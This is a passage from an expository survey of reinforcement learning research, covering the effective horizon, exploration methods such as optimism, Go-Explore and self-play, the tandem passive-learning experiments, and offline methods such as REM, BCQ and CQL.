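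Other guarantees assume a simple structure in the environment. One measure of this structure is the Bellman rank, which is the rank of a table with a row for each data-gathering policy and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the candidate's average violation of the Bellman equation in the states that the policy reaches. If the rank is low, a few rows determine all the others, so the agent can reject wrong candidates after testing them under a few well-chosen policies. For example, a robot's camera may produce millions of different images of a building with only 20 rooms, but if only the room matters, the rank is small. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of such measures, developed between 2017 and 2021, that replace the number of states and actions with the problem's intrinsic difficulty.

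These structural results do not transfer easily to neural networks. *Going Beyond Linear RL* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that Bellman rank is hard to bound for networks, and that a related measure, the eluder dimension, can be exponentially large for a single ReLU unit. The paper proves direct guarantees for learning with a simulator when the network has one hidden layer of k units. Under either completeness or an optimality gap, the sample complexity is polynomial in k and the number of features. The completeness condition can also take the form of policy completeness, which requires the class to contain the Q-function of every policy. If the transitions are deterministic, realisability alone is enough, but the sample complexity is exponential in k. The proofs also require well-conditioned weights and the ability to query almost any combination of features, so they are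 far from covering the networks that DQN or PPO trains.

Completeness is criticised mainly because nobody knows whether practical networks satisfy it, even approximately. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* adds that enlarging a complete class can make it incomplete. In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding the function with value 1 in A and 2 in B breaks completeness, because that function's target is 1.98 in both states and neither function in the class has those values. Enlarging a class preserves realisability, since the larger class still contains the right answer. Engineers routinely enlarge their networks and don't expect learning to fail as a result, so a theory built on completeness fits their practice poorly.

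An environment has good coverability when some single distribution over states gives enough weight to everywhere the policies in the class might go. It is unknown whether an agent that plays each episode from the start can do without completeness in such an environment, though the blog post reports a conjecture that it cannot. If the agent can return to states it has already visited, a polynomial guarantee exists without completeness, because the agent can sample the next state again.

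Completeness is not always sufficient either. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) studies learners given a fixed dataset that covers only what the optimal policy does. Its counterexample has a complete class of four functions. Two opening actions are worth almost the same to an agent that plays perfectly afterwards, but the data shows how to continue well after only one of them. Knowing the values almost exactly therefore does not tell the learner which opening is safe. The learner has to work out which one leads to the situation covered by the data. Both openings pass through a large set of intermediate states that the four functions do not distinguish, and the dataset records single steps instead of whole episodes. The amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of intermediate states increases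 and the difference between the openings shrinks.

Researchers have also recently looked for assumptions closer to the benchmarks that engineers use. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a computationally efficient method that does not need Bellman completeness. It applies to problems where every policy's Q-function is linear in the features and the transitions are deterministic, though the starting state and rewards may be random. Many Atari games and standard control tasks, including simulated robots similar to Half-Cheetah, have deterministic transitions, but their Q-functions may not be linear in any features available in advance.

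### The effective horizon

Lower bounds describe the worst environment that fits their assumptions. PPO and DQN explore mostly at random, which is exponentially slow in the worst case, but they solve many games within a few million steps. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a property that distinguishes the games these algorithms solve from the ones they don't.

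They built a dataset called BRIDGE from 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. All 155 environments are deterministic, with 3 to 18 actions and horizons of 10 to 200 steps. They shortened some horizons to keep the number of states manageable. For each environment, a program enumerated every state, transition and reward, so they could calculate the exact Q-function of any policy, including one that chooses actions at random.

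In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value under random play. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives an example of how values under random play can mislead. A runner chooses between a ridge path and a forest path, each of which later splits into two branches. On the ridge, one branch always earns the reward and the other never does. In the forest, both branches earn it with probability 3/4. If the runner picks the branch at random, the ridge is worth 1/2 and the forest 3/4, so the forest looks better. But a runner who plans both choices should take the ridge, which is then worth 1.

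Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). Starting from the first state, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one with random play to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, then does the same from the next state. In the mountain race, GORP chooses the forest with k = 1 and the ridge with k = 2, given enough repeats. With A actions and a horizon of H, it takes H² × Aᵏ × m steps in total, which equals H² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is this exponent for the best choice of k:

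H_eff = min over k of (k + log_A mₖ)

Here mₖ is the smallest number of repeats that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, or infinity if no number is enough. In the worst case, any algorithm needs about H × Aᴴ/2 steps, so an effective horizon much shorter than the full one greatly reduces the number of steps needed.

In the game with one hidden reward, random play almost never finds the payoff, and H_eff is about as large as H. If every correct action earns 1, H_eff stays close to 1 and grows only with the logarithm of H. It stays just as small if all of those rewards arrive at the end of the episode, because the total return still shows whether the first action was good. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions here, H_eff is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, while the worst-case bound is above 10²⁵.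 PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN actually took. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the environments and DQN in 117.

| Basis of the bound | Rank correlation with steps needed (PPO / DQN) | Typical factor by which it is off (PPO / DQN) | Accuracy in predicting success (PPO / DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
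| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 72 billion / 55 billion | 63% / 76% |
| States × actions × horizon | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 67% / 77% |
| Planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 75% / 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 86% / 86% |

The planning window is how many steps ahead an agent must consider rewards to act well. The difficulty rankings from PPO's and DQN's results have a correlation of 0.77, and the effective horizon predicts each algorithm's ranking about as well as the other algorithm's results do. The success rates should be compared with a baseline of always predicting success, which would be right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. For DQN, the effective horizon is hardly more accurate than the planning window.

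Unlike most earlier bounds, the effective horizon also depends on the reward function and the initial policy. The team tested this by adding intermediate rewards to the gridworlds in 77 different ways that left the optimal policy unchanged. The effective horizon's predicted changes in difficulty correlated with the actual changes at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Predictions from the planning window correlated less strongly for PPO, at 0.20, but more strongly for DQN, at 0.70.

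We can learn little about neural networks from these results, because an agent in a deterministic environment with a fixed start can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions, without generalising to new states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* by giving each BRIDGE environment a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action. Their algorithm, SQIRL, collects random episodes as GORP does, but trains a network to predict the returns instead of averaging them separately for each state. It then bootstraps for only k − 1 rounds.

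For many function classes, the sample complexity of SQIRL is roughly the complexity of the class multiplied by A raised to a version of the effective horizon, along with smaller factors. The amount of data that supervised learning needs for a rich class is therefore multiplied by the amount needed to look ahead. With few rounds of bootstrapping, errors also have few chances to grow as they did in the two-state example. When k = 1, there is no bootstrapping, and the network only has to learn the values of random play by ordinary supervised learning.

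SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 randomised environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. The team tuned k and m separately for each environment, so the comparison shows what SQIRL can do with favourable settings, not how practical it is. The match in performance suggests that PPO and DQN benefit from the same properties of the environments as SQIRL, but it doesn't prove that they learn the same way.

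Karwowski and Douglas propose an explanation for the pattern. They call a policy incoherent if it chooses its current action as though a different policy would choose its later actions, as the runner who avoids the ridge does. In 140 small random environments, they measured the incoherence of the policy that results from conditioning random play on success. Incoherence was higher where the estimated effective horizon was longer, but the correlation was only 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.39). They also prove that repeatedly retraining such a policy on its own behaviour never lowers its return, and leads to an optimal policy if the initial policy gives every action some probability. The proof assumes exact probabilities, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking an action is enough, but an agent that learns from sampled episodes would almost certainly never try that action.

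## Why does a learner's own behaviour limit what it can discover?

Because a reinforcement learner gathers its own training data, it has no evidence about actions that its policy never takes. Some environments, such as the game with one hidden reward, give any learner too few clues. In many others, the learner misses the available clues because of how it chooses actions.

### The combination lock

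The standard example is the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to the computer scientists Koenig and Simmons. Suppose a lock has 20 steps. At each step, one action leads to the next step and the other leads to a dead state, which the agent can recognise but can't leave until the episode ends. The only reward is 1 for getting all 20 steps right. A 20-entry table of the correct action at each step represents the solution exactly.

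An agent that plays at random opens the lock with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once per million episodes. An agent that records its failures needs at most 21 episodes. It repeats the steps it already knows, then guesses until it either opens the lock or reaches the dead state. If it reaches the dead state, the other action must be right at that step, so after at most 20 failures it knows the whole sequence. Half the guesses are right on average, so the agent typically needs about 11 episodes.

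In the game with one hidden reward, a wrong turn looks the same as a right one, but in the lock, the dead state shows the agent which step went wrong. How the agent uses that information determines whether it needs 21 episodes or a million.

Common algorithms make little use of it. If Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, every target is also zero until the agent happens to play the whole correct sequence, so the estimates never change before then. An ε-greedy agent like DQN therefore has no basis for preferring any action. It plays at random if it breaks ties at random, and can do much worse if it always breaks them in favour of the first action on its list. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the correct action is second on a list of two at 10 of the 20 steps. The agent takes the first action with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.05, so it opens the lock about once in 17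 trillion episodes. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) argues that ε-greedy is also no better than random play, and probably worse, on locks in which greedy actions undo the agent's progress.

Policy gradient methods have the same problem. REINFORCE weights each update by the return, so an episode without reward leaves the policy unchanged. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes a similar environment in which one of four actions moves the agent forward and the other three move it back. Random play almost never reaches the end, so the gradient estimated from its episodes is almost always zero. The true gradient is tiny but not zero. In the 20-step lock, if a separate parameter sets the odds at each step, the gradient for each parameter is about one two-millionth.

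Whether an agent can learn to open the lock depends heavily on its starting policy. An agent that starts with a 90% chance of picking the correct action at each step opens the lock in 12% of episodes, and ordinary training can improve it from there. This is one reason to pretrain a language model before applying reinforcement learning.

Many environments are much easier than the lock. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in most of the BRIDGE environments, a learner can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value under random play. But ε-greedy can still fail in an environment that needs little planning. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) describes cases where the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one, yet distracting rewards slightly further ahead mislead an ε-greedy learner.

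### Planned exploration

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the term deep exploration for behaviour that takes account of what an action will let the agent learn later. An agent that explores deeply may accept a series of losses to reach a place where it can learn something.

In one example, a diver starts at the top left of a grid of N by N cells and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. She doesn't know in advance which of her two actions moves her right in each cell. Each move to the right along the diagonal reduces her reward by 0.01/N. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of -1, with equal probability. She can only reach it by moving right at every step.

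| Method | How the agent chooses | Episodes needed to learn the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pure exploitation | Takes the best action by its current estimates | May never learn it |
| Random perturbation | Does the same, with some random actions | About 2ᴺ |
| Myopic exploration | Also values what the next step will teach it | May never learn it |
| Optimism | Assumes treasure until it has seen a bomb | At most N |
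| Randomised value functions | Acts on one plausible guess for a whole episode | About 2N at most, on average |

With N = 50, random perturbation needs about a quadrillion episodes, while optimism needs at most 50. Myopic exploration fails even though it is designed to gain information, because the useful information is 49 steps away. Once the diver knows which action means "right" in the first cell, moving right there lowers her reward and teaches her nothing immediately, so she stops doing it.

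For small environments, optimism has a precise form. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) analyses an algorithm called UCB-VI, which counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state and adds a bonus to actions with low counts. With total reward capped at 1, its estimate is

Q(s, a) = min(1, r + average value of the next state + b(s, a))

The bonus b(s, a) is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s at that step. The "next state" term also contains bonuses, so an untried action raises the value of every state that leads to it. In the lock, an agent that knows the first five steps gives each untried action at step six the maximum value of 1. The Bellman equation passes that value back to the first step, so the agent repeats the five known steps to reach the sixth without needing a reward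 along the way.

UCB-VI's total shortfall over T episodes grows at most roughly as HS√(AT), with S states, A actions and horizon H. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this guarantees an average shortfall below 0.5 after about 1.5 million episodes of the 20-step lock, which is no fewer than random play needs. The bound is loose because it also covers environments with random transitions. But the number of episodes it requires grows slowly with the length of the lock. For a 50-step lock it is about 54 million, while random play needs about a quadrillion.

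Counting doesn't work when the agent sees images, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Randomised value functions don't need counts. Before each episode, the agent adds random noise to its recorded data, fits a value function to the result, and acts greedily on that function. Where it has a lot of data, the noise averages out and the fits from different episodes agree. Where it has little, the fits vary widely, and some give values high enough that the agent tries the actions it knows little about. The agent has to keep the same function for the whole episode, because a diver who changes her guess at every step won't keep moving right. Osband and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm drew a new sample at every step and therefore did not explore deeply. Their regret bound applies only when the values are stored in a table, though they also used the method with neural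 networks to balance a pole on a cart.

Novelty bonuses, also called intrinsic motivation, replace counts with a learned measure of unfamiliarity. In random network distillation (RND), the agent trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is high for unfamiliar observations and falls with repetition, so the agent adds it to the reward. Osband and colleagues object that such a bonus helps only if it measures similarity in a way that suits the task, and the task provides no signal for learning this. Two screens may differ by only a few pixels but differ greatly in importance, for instance because one shows a key. Bonuses that reward surprise may also keep an agent watching a screen of random static, because static is always surprising.

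Other researchers have built algorithms for locks whose states the agent sees only through noisy, high-dimensional observations. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests its algorithm, HOMER, on a lock with 10 actions and up to 100 steps, where small rewards lure the agent off the correct path. At 100 steps, random play would succeed with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) reports that both HOMER and its own method, BRIEE, solve the 100-step lock, and that BRIEE needs fewer episodes. Both methods rely on the observations coming from only a few underlying states.

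### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a network of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding deadly hazards. Long stretches of correct play earn no points, so for years researchers used it as the main practical test of exploration. The first *Go-Explore* paper (2019) lists early scores of 100 for Bootstrapped DQN, a neural network version of randomised value functions, and 2,500 for Self-Imitation Learning, which trains the agent to repeat its own best episodes. The second score was close to the best result when that method came out. By 2020 the best average score under the standard test conditions was 11,618, above the human average of 4,753. On Pitfall, a similar game, no method had scored any points under those conditions by then.

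In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) blamed two problems for poor exploration. Detachment happens when an agent loses track of a promising area. For example, it may explore part of one corridor, use up the novelty bonus there, move to another corridor, and forget how to get back to the unexplored end of the first. Derailment happens when random actions prevent the agent from returning to a place it knows. If the agent has a 5% chance of a wrong action at each step, it completes a known 100-step path without a mistake only 0.6% of the time.

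Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It shrinks each game frame to a coarse greyscale image and counts frames that then look the same as one situation. It picks a situation from the archive, returns there by restoring the simulator's saved state, takes up to 100 random actions, and adds any new situations it finds. In the lock, an agent that acts at random needs a million tries, but it would need only about 20 on average if it always restarted from the furthest step it had reached.

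This search produces a sequence of actions, not a policy, and the sequence may fail if anything in the game varies. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase that trains a network with the backward algorithm. The network starts near the end of a recorded run and uses reinforcement learning to learn how to finish it. As it succeeds, the starting point moves earlier. In this phase the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the network chose, so the network has to learn to cope with unexpected actions.

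The trained networks averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall, where the human average is 6,463. When the researchers defined the archive by room, position, level and keys instead of by shrunken images, the average on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Networks can therefore represent far better policies for Montezuma's Revenge than the ones earlier agents found. The earlier agents' own networks may have been too small, but exploration was the most likely obstacle.

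Restoring saved states explains only part of the improvement. In another version, the agent had to return to earlier states by playing the game, using a policy trained to follow the best route it had found. With the hand-defined archive, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. After returning, the agent found over four times as many new situations by exploring with the policy as by taking random actions, because it could reuse skills it had already learned.

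A task with a simulated robot arm allowed a more direct comparison between Go-Explore and novelty bonuses. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count-based bonus, although it used the same grouping of situations as Go-Explore and received bonuses for touching the object. Go-Explore found successful runs for all four shelves in a fiftieth of the frames, and the networks trained on those runs succeeded 99% of the time.

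Montezuma's Revenge is still difficult for methods that train a policy to seek novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) notes that most of them fail to score at all. Its method, which uses a bonus based on learning progress, reached a non-trivial score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, argue that training a policy on a novelty bonus is wasteful because the bonus changes as the agent explores, so the policy must keep adjusting to it. Their method uses RND's error only to decide where to search. A group of simulated players takes short runs of random actions. Any player that fails restarts from the position of the surviving player with the highest score, or, if scores are tied, the one in the least familiar situation. The method needed about a tenth as many interactions as standard novelty-seeking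 agents. After training with the backward algorithm, its policies achieved the best results so far on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture among methods without game-specific knowledge. It also solved simulated robot-hand tasks from images with sparse rewards and no demonstrations. Like the original Go-Explore, it has to restore saved states during training, which is easy in a simulator but rarely practical with a physical robot.

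### When exploring is harder than predicting

Exploring the lock well takes very little computation. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) shows that in some environments, exploration requires more computation than the corresponding supervised learning problem.

In a block MDP, every observation comes from one of a small number of hidden states, and an unknown decoding function recovers the hidden state from the observation. Rewards and movement between hidden states depend only on the hidden state and the action. For example, a robot may only need to know which of 20 rooms its camera shows. The number of episodes an agent needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states and the logarithm of the number of candidate decoding functions. However, the computing time of known general methods is polynomial in the number of candidates, which for neural networks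 is exponential in the number of units.

The matching prediction problem is regression, where the learner is given observations with noisy labels that depend only on the hidden state and must predict the average label for a new observation. In the exploration problem, the agent gets no reward and has to find a set of policies that together reach every hidden state about as often as any policy could.

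The proof relies on the difficulty of learning parities with noise. In this problem, a learner must find a secret subset of n positions from examples. Each example is a random string of n bits plus an extra bit, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in the secret positions and 0 if it has an even number. If the secret positions are the first and third, the string 1011 has two 1s there, so the extra bit is 0. Without noise, about n examples are enough to find the secret positions by solving linear equations. Now suppose the extra bit is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. Golowich and colleagues assume that as δ shrinks, the time needed to find the secret positions grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ. More exactly, they assume that no algorithm can substantially improve on the best known one when the noise is very high.

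A two-step version of their construction shows where the extra difficulty comes from. The hidden state is a random bit. Action 0 leaves it unchanged and action 1 flips it, so an agent that could read the bit could always reach state 0. Each observation contains a noisy parity example whose extra bit is flipped whenever the hidden bit is 1. It also contains an encrypted copy of the hidden bit, which ensures that a decoding function exists.

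In regression, the learner can combine the label with the extra bit, which cancels the hidden bit and leaves an ordinary parity example with somewhat more noise. If δ = 0.01 and the label is right 75% of the time, the result is wrong 49.5% of the time. An exploring agent has no labels, so it can only combine the two observations from one episode. This also cancels the hidden bit, but it adds together two very noisy examples, and the result is wrong 49.98% of the time. In general, the learner's advantage over guessing is proportional to δ in regression and to δ² in exploration. If the parity assumption holds, that difference makes exploration harder.

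In the two-step version, random play reaches each state half the time, so exploration is hard only if the agent must reach a state almost every time. The full construction has more steps and a counter that advances whenever the agent's action matches the current hidden bit. Reaching the highest count is like opening a lock whose combination changes every episode and is displayed in code. For any fixed power, Golowich and colleagues construct a family of such environments in which exploration takes longer than regression by at least that power of the problem's size. The size is measured by the horizon, the numbers of actions and hidden states, and the logarithm of the number of decoding functions.

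The paper sets out several limits to its result. The result covers only exploration without a reward. The construction's horizon is so short, at two or three steps for a million-bit secret, that an agent pursuing a given reward could succeed in less time than the regression takes. The regression is also easier only for observations that come from the environments in question. Finally, both problems are very hard, and the gap between them is fairly small. The theorem doesn't rule out that exploration always takes at most the square of the time for regression. Nobody has proved a stronger theorem in which regression takes polynomial time while exploration remains infeasible.

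Another of their theorems does cover learning with a reward. It shows that, under a different cryptographic assumption, an efficient agent can fail even with access to a solver for the regression problem. In the environments used for the proof, all fixed sequences of actions lead to the same distribution over hidden states, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them and has no useful labels to give the solver.

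Exploration does reduce to regression in some simpler settings, such as problems with a single decision, environments with deterministic transitions, and learning from a dataset that already covers everything the agent might need. The ordinary combination lock is deterministic, so this kind of hardness doesn't explain why DQN fails to open it.

### Changing what the agent can reach

Changing the environment while the agent learns can also help it explore. A curriculum is a sequence of tasks in which each one prepares the agent for the next. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on finding the shapes of molecules, analyses a curriculum of locks with 1 step, then 2, and so on up to T. Each lock adds only one new step to learn, so random exploration is enough. The total number of steps grows roughly as AT³, where A is the number of actions, compared with 2ᵀ for starting on the longest lock. The backward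 algorithm builds a similar curriculum from the end of the lock. An agent that starts at the last step of the 20-step lock succeeds half the time by guessing, and it can learn the whole lock in about 40 episodes. However, someone has to supply starting points on the correct path.

Competition can produce a curriculum without anyone designing it. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine a one-player version of Go in which the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to place stones along the edge, and once the player discovers this, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player turns it into a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

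In exploration by exploitation, two competing agents each play the best policy they know. When an agent's opponent improves, that policy stops working, and adapting takes the agent into situations it hasn't seen before, so neither agent has to choose deliberately between exploring and winning.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent is never far too strong or too weak. Equally good players each win about half of their decisive games. Unlike an agent facing the lock, they regularly receive rewards that distinguish better play from worse. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaZero later learned chess, Go and shogi.

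In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when all of them were out of sight, and the seekers earned one when they could see any hider. The agents earned nothing for using objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million episodes later the hiders began locking the ramps far away. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

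Agents trained to seek novelty in the same world needed someone to specify which parts of it were interesting. When a count-based bonus depended only on the positions of boxes, agents moved the boxes a great deal. When the bonus covered everything the agents could observe, they moved much less and barely touched the boxes. In hide-and-seek, no one had to specify what was interesting, because competing against opponents made boxes and ramps useful.

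The skills from hide-and-seek transferred only partly to new tasks. Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five tests and compared them with agents first trained to seek novelty and agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three tests, but not on counting hidden objects or building a shelter around a fixed target. The original training needed a huge amount of experience, and fewer strategies appeared when the starting layouts varied less. The researchers expected no strategies in this game beyond the six stages they saw.

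Leibo and colleagues warn that competition doesn't guarantee progress, because a sequence of challenges can run in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours rock, the other learns paper, which makes scissors the best reply. Each change improves a player's results against its current opponent, but the third change leads back to rock. More complex games can cycle too if the agents forget how to beat old strategies. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a varied collection of past policies as well as the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner whose opponent plays all three moves equally often gains nothing by switching.

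## Can a network learn as well from another agent's experience?

Q-learning can in principle learn from the recorded experience of an agent that has already learned the task, because its targets do not depend on who chose the actions. In practice, a network trained this way often plays far worse than the one that gathered the data, even when both have the same architecture and see the same examples. This suggests that poor exploration is not the only problem.

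In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained pairs of agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent in each pair controlled the robot, and both learned from the resulting data with the same actor-critic algorithm. The agent that never acted did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the other agent's stayed stable.

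Fujimoto and colleagues blamed extrapolation error, which occurs when a network assigns unrealistic values to states and actions that are rare or missing in its data. A bootstrapped target includes the value of the action the learner would take next, and the data may contain no example of that action. Random transitions make the error worse because a finite dataset misrepresents what follows each action. The error also grows because training gives the most weight to the actions the data-gathering policy chose most often, which may not be the ones the learner would choose.

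### The tandem experiments

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this failure in detail in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

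In the tandem experiments, two Double-DQN agents, one active and one passive, start with different random weights. Double-DQN is a variant of DQN in which the current network picks the best next action and an older copy estimates its value. The active agent plays an Atari game and keeps its latest million transitions in a replay memory. Both agents train on the same batches from that memory, in the same order. Training lasts 200 iterations of a million steps each, and after every iteration both agents play the game for 500,000 steps to measure their scores.

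Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active agent. The same thing happened in simple control problems, in a set of miniature Atari-like games, and with R2D2, a more advanced agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy policies chose different actions in an average of more than 75% of the states in each game's replay memory. Their networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training continued.

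The two agents have the same function class and the same data, so their representation and experience gaps are identical. The passive agent's extra shortfall is therefore entirely due to the training gap.

### Testing three explanations

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes. Bootstrapping might amplify small errors, the data might contain too few examples of the actions that the active agent rejects, and the network might extrapolate wrongly to those actions.

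To test whether bootstrapping was the cause, they trained the passive network on targets computed by the active agent's networks, so both agents had the same inputs and targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but the gap in scores shrank only slightly, and the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but does not cause it.

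Changing the data had a larger effect. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent achieved a substantially larger fraction of the active agent's score. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action, made little difference, presumably because it adds few examples of the actions the agent rejects. Giving the passive agent a larger replay memory mostly delayed its decline.

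In a forked version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent normally for a while and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy started with a good policy and learned from data generated by that same policy, yet its play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. The decline was slower when the copy trained instead on the original's last replay memory, which contained play from many successive versions of the policy.

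The researchers then removed bootstrapping from the forked version. The copy only had to predict the returns that the original had received, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its predictions became accurate on the recorded data, but the policy that chose the action with the highest predicted value still collapsed. Accurate predictions for the usual action do not help if the network overestimates an alternative enough for the policy to choose it.

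Several other tests pointed to the network's extrapolation:

- Training the passive network more often on the same data made it worse, so a lack of training was not the problem.
- A better optimiser raised both agents' scores but left the relative difference about the same.
- When the passive network borrowed the active network's early layers, it did better the more layers it borrowed. If it trained only the last, linear layer, it matched the active agent.
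- Training the passive network to reproduce all of the active network's Q-values greatly reduced the difference and eliminated it in some games.

In small control problems, the difference was also smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones.

### Why acting corrects errors

A simplified example shows how two agents can learn differently from the same data. Suppose moving left in some state is worth 10 and moving right is worth 4, but the active agent's network values moving right at 11. The agent moves right, receives about 4, and adds that result to the replay memory. Training on this result then lowers the network's estimate.

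Now suppose that only the passive network makes this mistake. The active agent's network correctly rates left higher, so the agent keeps moving left. If it takes a random action 1% of the time, it moves right on only one visit in 200. The data corrects the active agent's mistakes but contains few examples that would correct the passive network's estimate, and updates for other states may push that estimate up again. When the passive agent plays the game, it moves right and may reach states that the active agent seldom visited, where the passive network's estimates are even less reliable.

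Ostrovski and colleagues describe this as a network exploiting gaps in the data. Training sets the estimated values of common actions but lets those of rare actions drift, and a greedy policy then selects actions whose values have drifted too high. A more flexible network has more ways to fit the common actions while getting the rare ones wrong. An agent that chooses its own actions can correct these errors, because it tries the actions it overestimates and learns from the results. The researchers conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless something else constrains the network.

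The researchers tested the remedy by letting the passive agent generate some of its own training data. When 10–20% of the data came from its own play, the difference shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. The evidence for the conjecture is still indirect because the researchers did not measure the network's extrapolation. Most of their detailed tests also used Double-DQN on four games.

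### Learning from fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. It is attractive for robotics and health care, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) found that it can work very well, although the tandem results suggest that it should fail. They recorded the entire training history of DQN agents on 60 Atari games, about 50 million transitions per agent, and trained new agents on these records alone.

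An offline copy of the original DQN outscored the fully trained online agent in only 17 games. Replacing its optimiser with the more modern Adam raised that number to 41. The best method, Random Ensemble Mixture (REM), outscored the online agent in 49. REM trains many Q-estimates together by applying the Bellman equation to random weighted averages of them.

Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the difference between Agarwal and colleagues' results and their own. Their passive agents also saw a whole training history, but only through a moving window of the latest million transitions. Agarwal and colleagues' agents could always sample from the full record, including the early stages, in which DQN tried many actions that it later rejected. Results are much worse with narrow data. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing methods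 trained on Atari data from a single policy scored below both online DQN and that policy.

Conservative methods try to prevent extrapolation error by keeping the learner close to its data. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), introduced by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a second network to propose actions similar to the recorded ones, adjusts these proposals slightly, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in small deterministic environments, a version of this approach does at least as well as the policy that gathered the data, starting from any state in the dataset.

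Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the values instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual loss:

α × (average Q of the actions the learner prefers − average Q of the recorded actions)

Minimising this term lowers the values of actions that the learner likes but the data rarely contains. If the values are stored in a table, one round of training sets

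Q(s, a) = target − α × (π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1)

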